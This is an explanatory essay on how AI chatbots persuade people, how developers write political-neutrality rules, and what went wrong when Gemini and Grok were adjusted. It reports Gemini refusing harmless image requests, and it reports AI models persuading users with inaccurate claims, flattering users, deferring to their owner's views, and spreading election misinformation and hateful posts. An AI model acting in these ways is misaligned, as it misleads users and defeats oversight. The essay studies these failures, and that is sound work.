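If a model persuades people mainly through facts and arguments, it might persuade them just as well with misleading ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | Accuracy of claims, for / against (out of 100) |
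|---|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 / 91 |

OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. Participants also rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against them, so users can't reliably judge a conversation's accuracy by how helpful it seems.

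The instruction to be accurate helped in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was much less persuasive than without the instruction. The instruction therefore favors true beliefs, but only if whoever writes the model's instructions chooses to include it.

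A model can still mislead with true statements. For example, a model arguing that the American government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 could truthfully say that in 1962 military leaders proposed faking attacks to justify invading Cuba, but leave out that President Kennedy rejected the plan. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations where the model was told to be accurate, people who heard the case for a conspiracy increased their belief in it by an average of 8 points.

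The damage was reversible, at least straight away. In the version without safeguards, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to 6 points below its starting level. Outside a study, people may never have that second conversation. The participants were undecided at the start, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can convince people who firmly reject a theory. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may comply less often.

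### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary political issues on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

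The models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, but often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, its claims were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points while making 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

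The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth. A model pushed to produce more and more facts probably runs out of accurate ones and makes false claims instead.

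*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives stronger evidence that volume matters, because the AI was only as persuasive as human experts when it was limited in how much it could write. Volume may matter less for conspiracy beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, the shorter answers contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well. This may be because one good reply to a believer's main reason can be enough to change their mind, whereas no single fact settles whether a policy is good.

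The same method can also shift voters' preferences. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, Trump supporters who talked to a model backing Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada (about 1,500 people) and Poland (about 2,100), opposition voters moved by around 10 points. These effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia notes that the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

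Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even when told to be truthful. The models may have learned fewer accurate arguments for these candidates, in which case campaigns using the same model would misinform voters to different degrees. The finding doesn't show that the candidates had worse policies.

### Fact-checks in public

On the social network X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and the answer appears publicly. Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined about 1.7 million such requests made between February and September 2025 to Grok and to a similar account run by the search company Perplexity. The people asking Grok were more often Republicans, and those asking Perplexity were more often Democrats. Both bots rated Republicans' posts as less accurate than Democrats' on average, despite Grok's conservative reputation.

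The two bots gave the same verdict on a post only about half the time, and in about 14% of cases one called it true and the other false. In a sample of 100 posts, each agreed with professional fact-checkers somewhat less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

People in both parties use these fact-checks but don't always accept them equally. In a survey experiment with about 1,600 Americans, the bots' verdicts improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A short public verdict contains little evidence, so readers may rely more on its source than they would in a long conversation.

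Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) found in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* that people believed misinformation more when it matched their existing views, though less so after learning that the automated fact-checker was 97% accurate. Publishing an automated fact-checker's measured accuracy might therefore help if the figure is high.

### Correcting a belief nobody asked about

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and many had just described their beliefs to the researchers. A user who mentions a conspiracy theory while asking for something else has not invited a discussion of it.

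The argument from autonomy is that adults have the right to decide which of their opinions to discuss. Someone who wants gardening advice and gets a lecture on politics has lost control of the conversation. A chatbot is more concerning than an opinionated friend because it can produce arguments faster than the user can check them. Developers' rules against steering users reflect a similar worry.

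Honesty is one reason to correct a false belief, because silence can mislead. If a model builds its help on a false premise, the user may reasonably assume that it accepts the premise. Correction can also serve autonomy, since people make better choices about their own lives when they have the facts. But honesty doesn't require a model to volunteer every truth.

Suppose a user writes, "Chemtrails are killing my tomatoes. Which varieties can survive them?" A good answer might be:

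> The trails behind planes are mostly ice crystals and wouldn't hurt your tomatoes, so something else is probably killing them. Brown patches that spread in wet weather often mean blight. Crimson Crush and Mountain Magic both resist it well. What do the leaves look like?

Recommending varieties without mentioning the mistake would be dishonest, because it would imply that some tomatoes resist chemtrails. It would also fail the user, who could lose next year's crop to the same disease. But the correction should be short, for the reasons given in the autonomy argument. Half a sentence about ice crystals leaves the user free to ask more or return to the tomatoes, whereas three paragraphs on why people distrust governments would be an intrusion.

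The experiments support this restraint. One relevant message had most of the effect of a full conversation, so continuing to argue adds little. If the user does want to argue about chemtrails, the model can say upfront that it will argue against the theory, since knowing this in advance didn't detectably weaken the effect.

Suppose the user only wants the spelling corrected in an email to a friend that mentions chemtrails in passing. Correcting the spelling doesn't endorse the claim, so the model should leave the claim alone. But if the email tells the friend to stop giving her son his asthma inhaler because chemtrails are the real cause of his asthma, the user's right to hold an opinion doesn't justify the risk to the child. The model should then say that the claim is false and the advice is dangerous, even though the user didn't ask.

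A model that keeps quiet may still influence people. Stray and colleagues cite research in which conversations with a model changed political attitudes even though nobody intended to persuade anyone. Still, correcting a fact that the answer depends on is clearly different from volunteering a view about values. If the gardener had complained that the government should tax flights more heavily, the model would have had nothing to correct and could have gone straight to the question about tomatoes.

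## What do developers tell and train their models to do?

Some developers publish rules about when a model should correct factual errors and when it should withhold its opinions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic published a short list of ideal behaviours for political conversations in November 2025 and a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. Neither company claims that its models always follow the rules.

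### OpenAI's Model Spec

Under the October 2025 version, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, so the model should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It should also avoid false neutrality where no reasonable opposing view exists. In one example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the answer OpenAI labels as wrong begins by calling this a complex question.

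Another rule is that no topic is off limits. OpenAI considers refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because the refusal supports the status quo. The Model Spec gives two bad answers to a question about Tiananmen Square. One is a refusal, and the other describes the square's parades and monuments but leaves out the massacre of 1989. The second is worse for the reader because it looks like a real answer.

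Users can still ask for one side of an argument. If someone wants a case for Stalin as a good leader, the model should write it, and OpenAI's sample answer mentions the millions of deaths before discussing industrialisation. Only an explicit instruction can override the default of objectivity. Context alone can override the rule about topics, so a bank's customer service bot could reasonably avoid politics.

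OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. The article mentions no change to the rules on slavery, genocide or sensitive topics. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an earlier revision that year clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

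The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The new version adds instructions on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want, which can itself create hard cases. For example, ChatGPT's memory led it to recommend a Democrat to a Michigan Democrat who had asked for voting advice. ChatGPT was using context as the instructions describe, but it also appears to have guessed at a political preference. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document and is asking the public where they disagree with it.

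### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic wants Claude to stay accurate on every topic, to avoid volunteering political opinions, and to use neutral terms rather than loaded ones where it can. Claude is meant to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. It is also meant to be able to describe each side's views in words that side would accept, and to treat people with different views respectfully.

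The constitution compares Claude to a judge or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides and keeps quiet about politics at work. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it. Being deliberately vague to avoid controversy counts as "epistemic cowardice" and breaks the document's rules on honesty. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's general approach is to write rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character.

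### Google and xAI

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, as they stood in 2025, resemble both. Gemini should offer several points of view on contested topics unless the user wants a particular one. If someone asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, it should explain that the landing was real and then mention some popular arguments against it.

Since May 2025, xAI has published Grok's system prompts. A version from that July allowed Grok to ignore a user's restrictions if they were meant to force a partisan answer or a certain format on a political question. OpenAI takes a different view of forced formats. In one of its examples, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No". OpenAI says the model should answer only "Yes". That works because hardly anyone would seriously defend the other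 answer. But a one-word reply to "Is capitalism good?" would mislead, so xAI's rule is better there.

### Meta's statement on left-leaning models

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and attributed this to the text available on the internet. It said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on such topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok. In the announcement, Meta did not include the test questions or explain how it had reduced the lean.

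Meta's explanation is incomplete, because post-training also seems to strengthen the lean, and Meta controls that stage. Meta's refusal figures also look better than what others found. In its suggested system prompt for Llama 4, Meta told the model not to refuse political and social prompts. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 Maverick still refused more often than any other model tested, even with Meta's system prompt. The two companies used different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

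Some critics thought Meta was pursuing balance at the expense of truth. The technology site 404 Media described the change as a push to the right. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, objected that Llama 4 brought up conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change someone's sexual orientation. Meta's chatbot had also falsely linked the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to the 2021 attack on the Capitol. In August 2025 Meta settled his lawsuit and took him on as an adviser on political bias.

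### One question under two rulebooks

Suppose a user asks, "Should my city bring in rent control? What do you think?" This is a mixed question, partly about facts and partly about values. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) found that San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control to more buildings helped tenants stay in their homes but led the affected landlords to cut the rental housing they supplied by 15%. Whether the protection is worth the loss depends partly on how much one cares about current tenants compared with people still looking for a home.

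| Part of the answer | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The effect on supply | Emphasise the best-supported finding | State clear findings plainly |
| Space for each side | In proportion to acceptance and evidence | Several perspectives where there is no consensus |
| The model's own view | It can say that it has no opinion | It can decline without denying that it has one |
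| The user insists on a side | One sample answer flips an imaginary coin | It can go on declining |

Both models should therefore report the San Francisco finding and explain the trade-off, and the first two paragraphs of their answers could be almost identical. They would differ in how they answer "What do you think?" A model following OpenAI's sample answer on affirmative action would say it has no opinion and offer to explain the arguments, while Claude could say it would rather not give its view on such a question. If a model would consistently favour one side when forced to choose, "I don't have any opinions" is at least debatable. Anthropic's wording is safer because it makes no claim about the model's internal state. The coin flip is a joke, but a user who doesn't realise that may take "YES" as advice.

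Models can behave quite differently from how their developers tell them to. In Timoneda's study, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position on abortion, although OpenAI's rule for the very similar question of euthanasia is to take no stance. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom took a position, which fits Anthropic's rules much better, but it treated liberal and conservative users differently.

### Conflicts within the rules

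OpenAI wants the model to give each view attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict. In a 2012 poll of leading American economists, 81% disagreed that rent limits had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing, and 2% agreed. If 60% of a city's residents believed that such limits do improve the supply, that belief would deserve more than half the answer based on its acceptance among residents, but only a sentence based on the evidence. A model can mostly avoid this conflict by using evidence to divide the space between factual claims and using acceptance only for differences in values.

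The exception for fundamental human rights has a similar gap. Many opponents of abortion consider it a violation of the right to life, and many supporters think a ban violates women's rights. Both could cite the rule that requires the model to condemn slavery. In March 2026 OpenAI said that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason to keep the list of moral questions the models treat as settled short, but OpenAI still has to decide what goes on it.

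Some of Anthropic's training goals are also in tension with each other. Anthropic has trained Claude not to produce rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or serve as propaganda. Yet its even-handedness test includes requests for persuasive political essays, and counts a refusal against the model. The word "unduly" may reconcile the two, but it leaves much to judgement. Anthropic has also trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. An accurate answer about the 2020 election may sound liberal, so Claude can't always satisfy both this goal and the rule about accuracy.

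Finally, both companies let businesses that build on their models change the defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model answers a user's question with "No" and an argument against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Its policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that prevent users from forming informed opinions. Anthropic similarly doesn't require its business customers to follow its rules on politics, so people who trust Claude to be even-handed on Anthropic's own website can't assume the same of another company's app that uses Claude.

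### System prompts and character traits

The easiest way to apply a rule is to put it in the system prompt. Anthropic added its six behaviours to Claude's system prompt and reports that prompts can make a substantial difference, though they are not foolproof. An instruction to be neutral also worked in Westwood and colleagues' study. But a system prompt doesn't change the model, so the effect ends when a business replaces the prompt with its own.

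In character training, Anthropic writes down traits such as "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". Claude then gets a higher reward during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for answers that come closer to the traits, which changes the model so that it is more likely to give such answers. Anthropic has used political traits since early 2024. It tested the finished models with the system prompt in place, so their even-handedness scores can't show how much the traits contributed.

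### Turning a constitution into a reward

Companies rarely reveal how much weight each principle carries in training. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model in which anyone can see and change the weights. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 separate criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. Liberal and conservative argument are separate criteria, so an answer can score high on both or on neither. For the experiments they used 89 of the criteria, and the reward for an answer y was a weighted sum of its scores:

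R(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + w₈₉s₈₉(y)

Here, s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. To find starting weights, they had each of three small open models (from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI) rank possible answers according to the constitution, and chose the weights that best predicted the rankings. They then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. For every training question, they picked the answer with the highest reward and trained the model on those answers.

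The method used 2,000 questions covering 25 American political topics. As the political weights changed, all three models moved from liberal towards conservative answers, including on topics left out of the training. The range of their answers was about as wide as the range across existing models. Changing the political weights had little effect on how often the models helped with harmful requests, but a higher reward for helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially Google's Gemma.

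The experiment also shows that a published principle is weak evidence of what a company's training rewards. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, but the weights that best matched Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive value, so training on them would have encouraged it. Because the weight was visible, Gaebler and colleagues could change it to a penalty, after which the models' ratings of a piece of writing depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

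### Experts who teach the grader

The quality of such a reward depends on the model that scores the answers. Goldfarb and colleagues, who work with the company Forum AI, tried to improve the scorer. They spent several hundred hours interviewing experts about how they judge AI answers, turned the experts' reasoning into written standards, and adjusted an automated grader until it reproduced their labels. On 159 answers that had been set aside, the grader reached an F1 score of 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for the direction of political lean. F1 combines the share of a grader's labels that are right with the share of relevant cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

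Goldfarb and colleagues argue that a capable model can't match an expert-based grader without help from experts. They asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards for judging sources. After correction for chance, the expert-based grader's agreement with the specialists on which sources were bad was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' versions. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the agents saw none of the experts' labels and had only one round of revision. It also tested only the judging of sources, not neutrality. Even the expert-based grader agreed only modestly with the specialists on the overall quality of an answer's sources, with a correlation of 0.37.

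Forum AI keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass the test, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for slant. Goldfarb and colleagues have used their grader only to assess finished answers, though a developer could use the scores from a grader like it as a reward in training.

### Does neutrality cost accuracy?

The weighted sum shows how it could. In this invented example, three answers to a question about rent control get scores out of 5, and accuracy has a weight of 1. The second-to-last column gives the reward when the political arguments have a weight of 0. The last column gives the reward after a developer adds 0.5 to the weight on conservative argument and subtracts 0.5 from the weight on liberal argument.

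| Answer | Accuracy | Liberal argument | Conservative argument | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If a model can produce only an accurate but one-sided answer and a balanced but less accurate one, rewarding balance more heavily makes it prefer the less accurate answer. If it can also produce an answer that is both accurate and balanced, it loses no accuracy. Such an answer is easy to write on rent control, because there are accurate points to make on both sides. There may be no such answer on whether vaccines cause autism, and a developer who keeps pushing for balance on that question will eventually reward a false statement.

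The way researchers measure political lean increases this risk. Gaebler and colleagues had a model judge whether liberal or conservative Americans would receive each answer more favourably. By that standard, a correct statement about global warming can count as leaning liberal. Their reward also includes accuracy criteria, which counteract the problem as long as they are weighted heavily enough.

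There is little evidence so far on whether political training makes models less accurate, but it is fairly reassuring. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, stayed broadly stable as the political weights changed, though some of the trained models scored below the originals. Neither test was designed to check the facts in political answers. Goldfarb and colleagues are still validating their grader for factual accuracy. However, Gaebler and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm reduced their accuracy.

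A developer could test how training for neutrality affects a model's accuracy by asking it the same few hundred factual questions before and after the training. Half the questions would have answers that liberals tend to resist, and the other half would have answers that conservatives tend to resist. If errors rise in only one half, the training has shifted the model's account of the facts towards one side, but if they rise in both, the model has probably become vaguer.

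## What happened when developers changed political answers?

The best-documented changes to models' political answers are ones that went wrong in public. They aren't a representative sample, because users rarely notice a change that works. Most of the known cases involve Grok, partly because Elon Musk publicly complains about its answers and partly because outsiders have been able to read many of its instructions.

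### Gemini's historical images

In early February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini app create images of people. Within three weeks users were sharing images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that the app seemed to refuse requests for images of white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from creating images of people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed two mistakes. Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce only one ethnicity, but it hadn't allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan called the adjustment "tuning", which leaves unclear whether Google had retrained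 the model or added words to users' requests. Google began restoring the feature for paying users that August.

The original aim was reasonable, because a request for "a doctor" leaves the doctor's ethnicity open. But Google applied the same rule to requests for a Viking, where the ethnicity is mostly implied.

### Grok on ballots and on its owner

After Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users it was too late to change the ballot in several states. Space War's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024) reports that on 5 August five states asked Musk in an open letter to fix the chatbot. Later that month X began directing people who asked Grok about the election to Vote.gov, a government website.

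In February 2025, users who looked at Grok's reasoning found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He wrote that Musk was not involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

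Removing the line did not obviously restore the old answers. TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* reports that when the outlet asked Grok on a Sunday who spread the most disinformation on X, it answered "Elon Musk". On Monday, after Babuschkin had announced the removal, Grok responded to the same question with six paragraphs on why the question was complex. xAI may have made another change, or Grok's answers may have varied without one.

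### "White genocide" in South Africa

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes its reply to someone who wanted to check a baseball pitcher's pay. Grok didn't mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated" while also noting that South African courts had called the claim "imagined", so the answer was falsely balanced as well as irrelevant. Musk had made similar accusations against South African politicians.

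Grok told one user that xAI had instructed it to address the topic. A model's account of its instructions is weak evidence because the model can make it up, but xAI largely confirmed this one. The company wrote that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the person who made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI didn't name the person. It promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

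### The posts praising Hitler

In June, Grok answered a question about political violence by saying that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added two published instructions telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

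Users noticed a shift to the right within days. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 8 July, Grok suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind "anti-white" activism, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled Grok's replies that evening and deleted posts.

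Many people blamed the new "politically incorrect" instruction, but xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said an update late on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. By removing lines and comparing the results, the company traced the behaviour to three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

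xAI didn't publish the results of those tests, so nobody outside can check whether the newer instruction also contributed. The company did bring back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers on 15 July, which suggests that it didn't regard that phrase as the main cause.

### Later changes

Musk kept correcting individual answers. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, an issue Musk has long campaigned on.

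By 2026 xAI was advertising how Grok's political answers differed from those of other chatbots. The Fox News report *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes posts promoting the test version of Grok 4.20. When asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok answered "No", ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, and Gemini called the answer complex. When asked for a yes or no on whether Trump was right to attack Iran, Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Claude and Gemini declined to choose.

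An xAI spokesperson called Grok's answers evidence-based, but no evidence can justify a one-word answer about whether the attack was right. xAI's July 2025 prompt had let Grok ignore a user's demand for a one-word answer if complying would force a partisan reply, but the promotion presented giving a one-word answer as a strength.

### How one sentence can change so much

The words in a system prompt affect the odds of each word in every reply. An instruction meant for one subject can therefore affect replies about any other unless the developer specifies when it applies, and even then the model may apply it in the wrong place. This would explain how an instruction about South Africa affected answers about baseball.

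Phrases also carry associations. People often call a remark "politically incorrect" when it insults somebody, so a model told to be politically incorrect may imitate insulting writing instead of looking for unpopular truths. Instructions can also combine badly. Asking a chatbot to match the tone of a post is harmless in a conversation about gardening, but in a hateful thread it amounts to asking for more hatred.

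The New York Times measured how xAI's prompt changes affected Grok by putting the old prompts back into the model and asking it 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey. By 11 July 2025, the changes had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025, quoting the newspaper). Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot, so the leftward shift was probably a side effect.

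A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant in Grok's answers on X that summer.

### Why changes in training are harder to find

The Times could run this test because the old prompts were available as text. Training changes a model's weights, which nobody can read as instructions, so outsiders have to infer the change from the model's answers, which vary by chance. Suppose retraining raises the share of one-sided answers from 50% to 60%. A tester would need nearly 400 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the old version.

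Even experts can mistake a change in a model's instructions for a change in its training. During the Hitler episode, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought that X was probably already running an early Grok 4 and that a fix would require retraining. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes her calling prompt changes and filters "Band-Aids". xAI later blamed Grok's instructions for the posts.

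Grok 4, released that week, showed that reading a model's system prompt may not explain its answers. On controversial questions it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering, although The Decoder notes that its system prompt didn't tell it to. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI made by xAI with no opinion of its own, it should look for what the company or Musk thought. The programmer Simon Willison found that xAI's fix included a new line in the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent" analysis. The more expensive Grok 4 Heavy refused to show users its prompt.

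Before the 2026 midterms, Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time and OpenAI's model chose Democrats 97% of the time. To separate the causes of these choices, the researchers then turned off web search for 30 races. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times, while Grok 4.7 chose three Democrats and declined 27 times.

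Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was in its weights and that Grok's came from what it searched for and found. The numbers fit that conclusion but don't show that anyone at either company intended the result. Grok's requests also included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. If these were instructions about searching, they could have influenced Grok's choices. The consumer apps refused to pick candidates when asked the same way, and OpenAI said the test didn't reflect normal use.

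### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and his complaint has some support. In a 2024 study, David Rozado found that Wikipedia associated right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative language. Grokipedia's slant can spread beyond its readers, because other chatbots have cited it and developers may train future models on it.

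*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' English articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. It based each politician's ideology on experts' ratings of their party rather than an AI model's classifications.

Their eight-part definition of neutrality follows Wikipedia's policy. A neutral article presents all significant views fairly and in proportion, takes no side, and uses factual rather than persuasive language. It separates facts from opinions, doesn't exaggerate fringe views or state seriously contested claims as facts, avoids judgemental words, and keeps an impartial tone.

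Four models rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). Vlahos and colleagues chose Grok to see whether it would go easy on its own work, Claude for its record in detecting bias, and DeepSeek and Mistral to add a Chinese and a European model. All four rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often:

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
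|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

Grokipedia described politicians from economically right-wing parties more favourably. Each standard deviation further right was associated with a rating 0.22 points more favourable. Support for gay rights was associated with slightly less favourable ratings in Grokipedia (−0.10) and slightly more favourable ones in Wikipedia (+0.08). Ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's, although these figures include differences between the judges.

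The ranking of the two encyclopedias is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the judges gave identical ratings only 24% of the time and nobody has checked their ratings against those of human readers. Using Wikipedia's definition might also favour Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This eases the concern, but language models have read so much of Wikipedia that they may treat its style as the standard of neutrality even without the definition.

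Like other ratings of slant, these don't measure accuracy. The audit also covers only one version of Grokipedia, collected in March 2026. It can't show whether the slant came from Grok's training or from the instructions for writing articles.

### Correction or manipulation?

Musk and his supporters see the changes to Grok as corrections of a bias from training, while critics see them as Musk imposing his politics. xAI's intervention alone doesn't show who is right, because a model that nobody has adjusted isn't neutral either, and most tests find that chatbots lean left. People have proposed several ways to tell a correction from manipulation, and the cases show how well three of them work.

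| Change | Could users find out? | Same rule for all sides? | Evidence for the new answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety in Gemini's images | Not beforehand | Apparently not, given the refusals | No, some images contradicted history |
| Sending voters to Vote.gov | Yes, in the answer itself | Yes | Yes |
| Ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump | Yes, by looking at the prompt | No | No |
| "White genocide" replies | Only after the replies went wrong | No | No |
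| Allowing "politically incorrect" claims | Yes, xAI published it | In form, though Musk wanted less "woke" answers | None for the posts about Jews |
| Low fertility as the greatest threat | Musk announced a fix | xAI gave no general rule | None could settle it |

Whether a company disclosed a change is the easiest test to apply. The New Republic (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed that companies may commit fraud when they steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". Disclosure helped in February 2025, when users found the bad instruction and xAI removed it. But a change can be disclosed and still be slanted, and few people who ask Grok about a post will read its prompts on GitHub first. Publishing the prompt also didn't reveal the old instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts.

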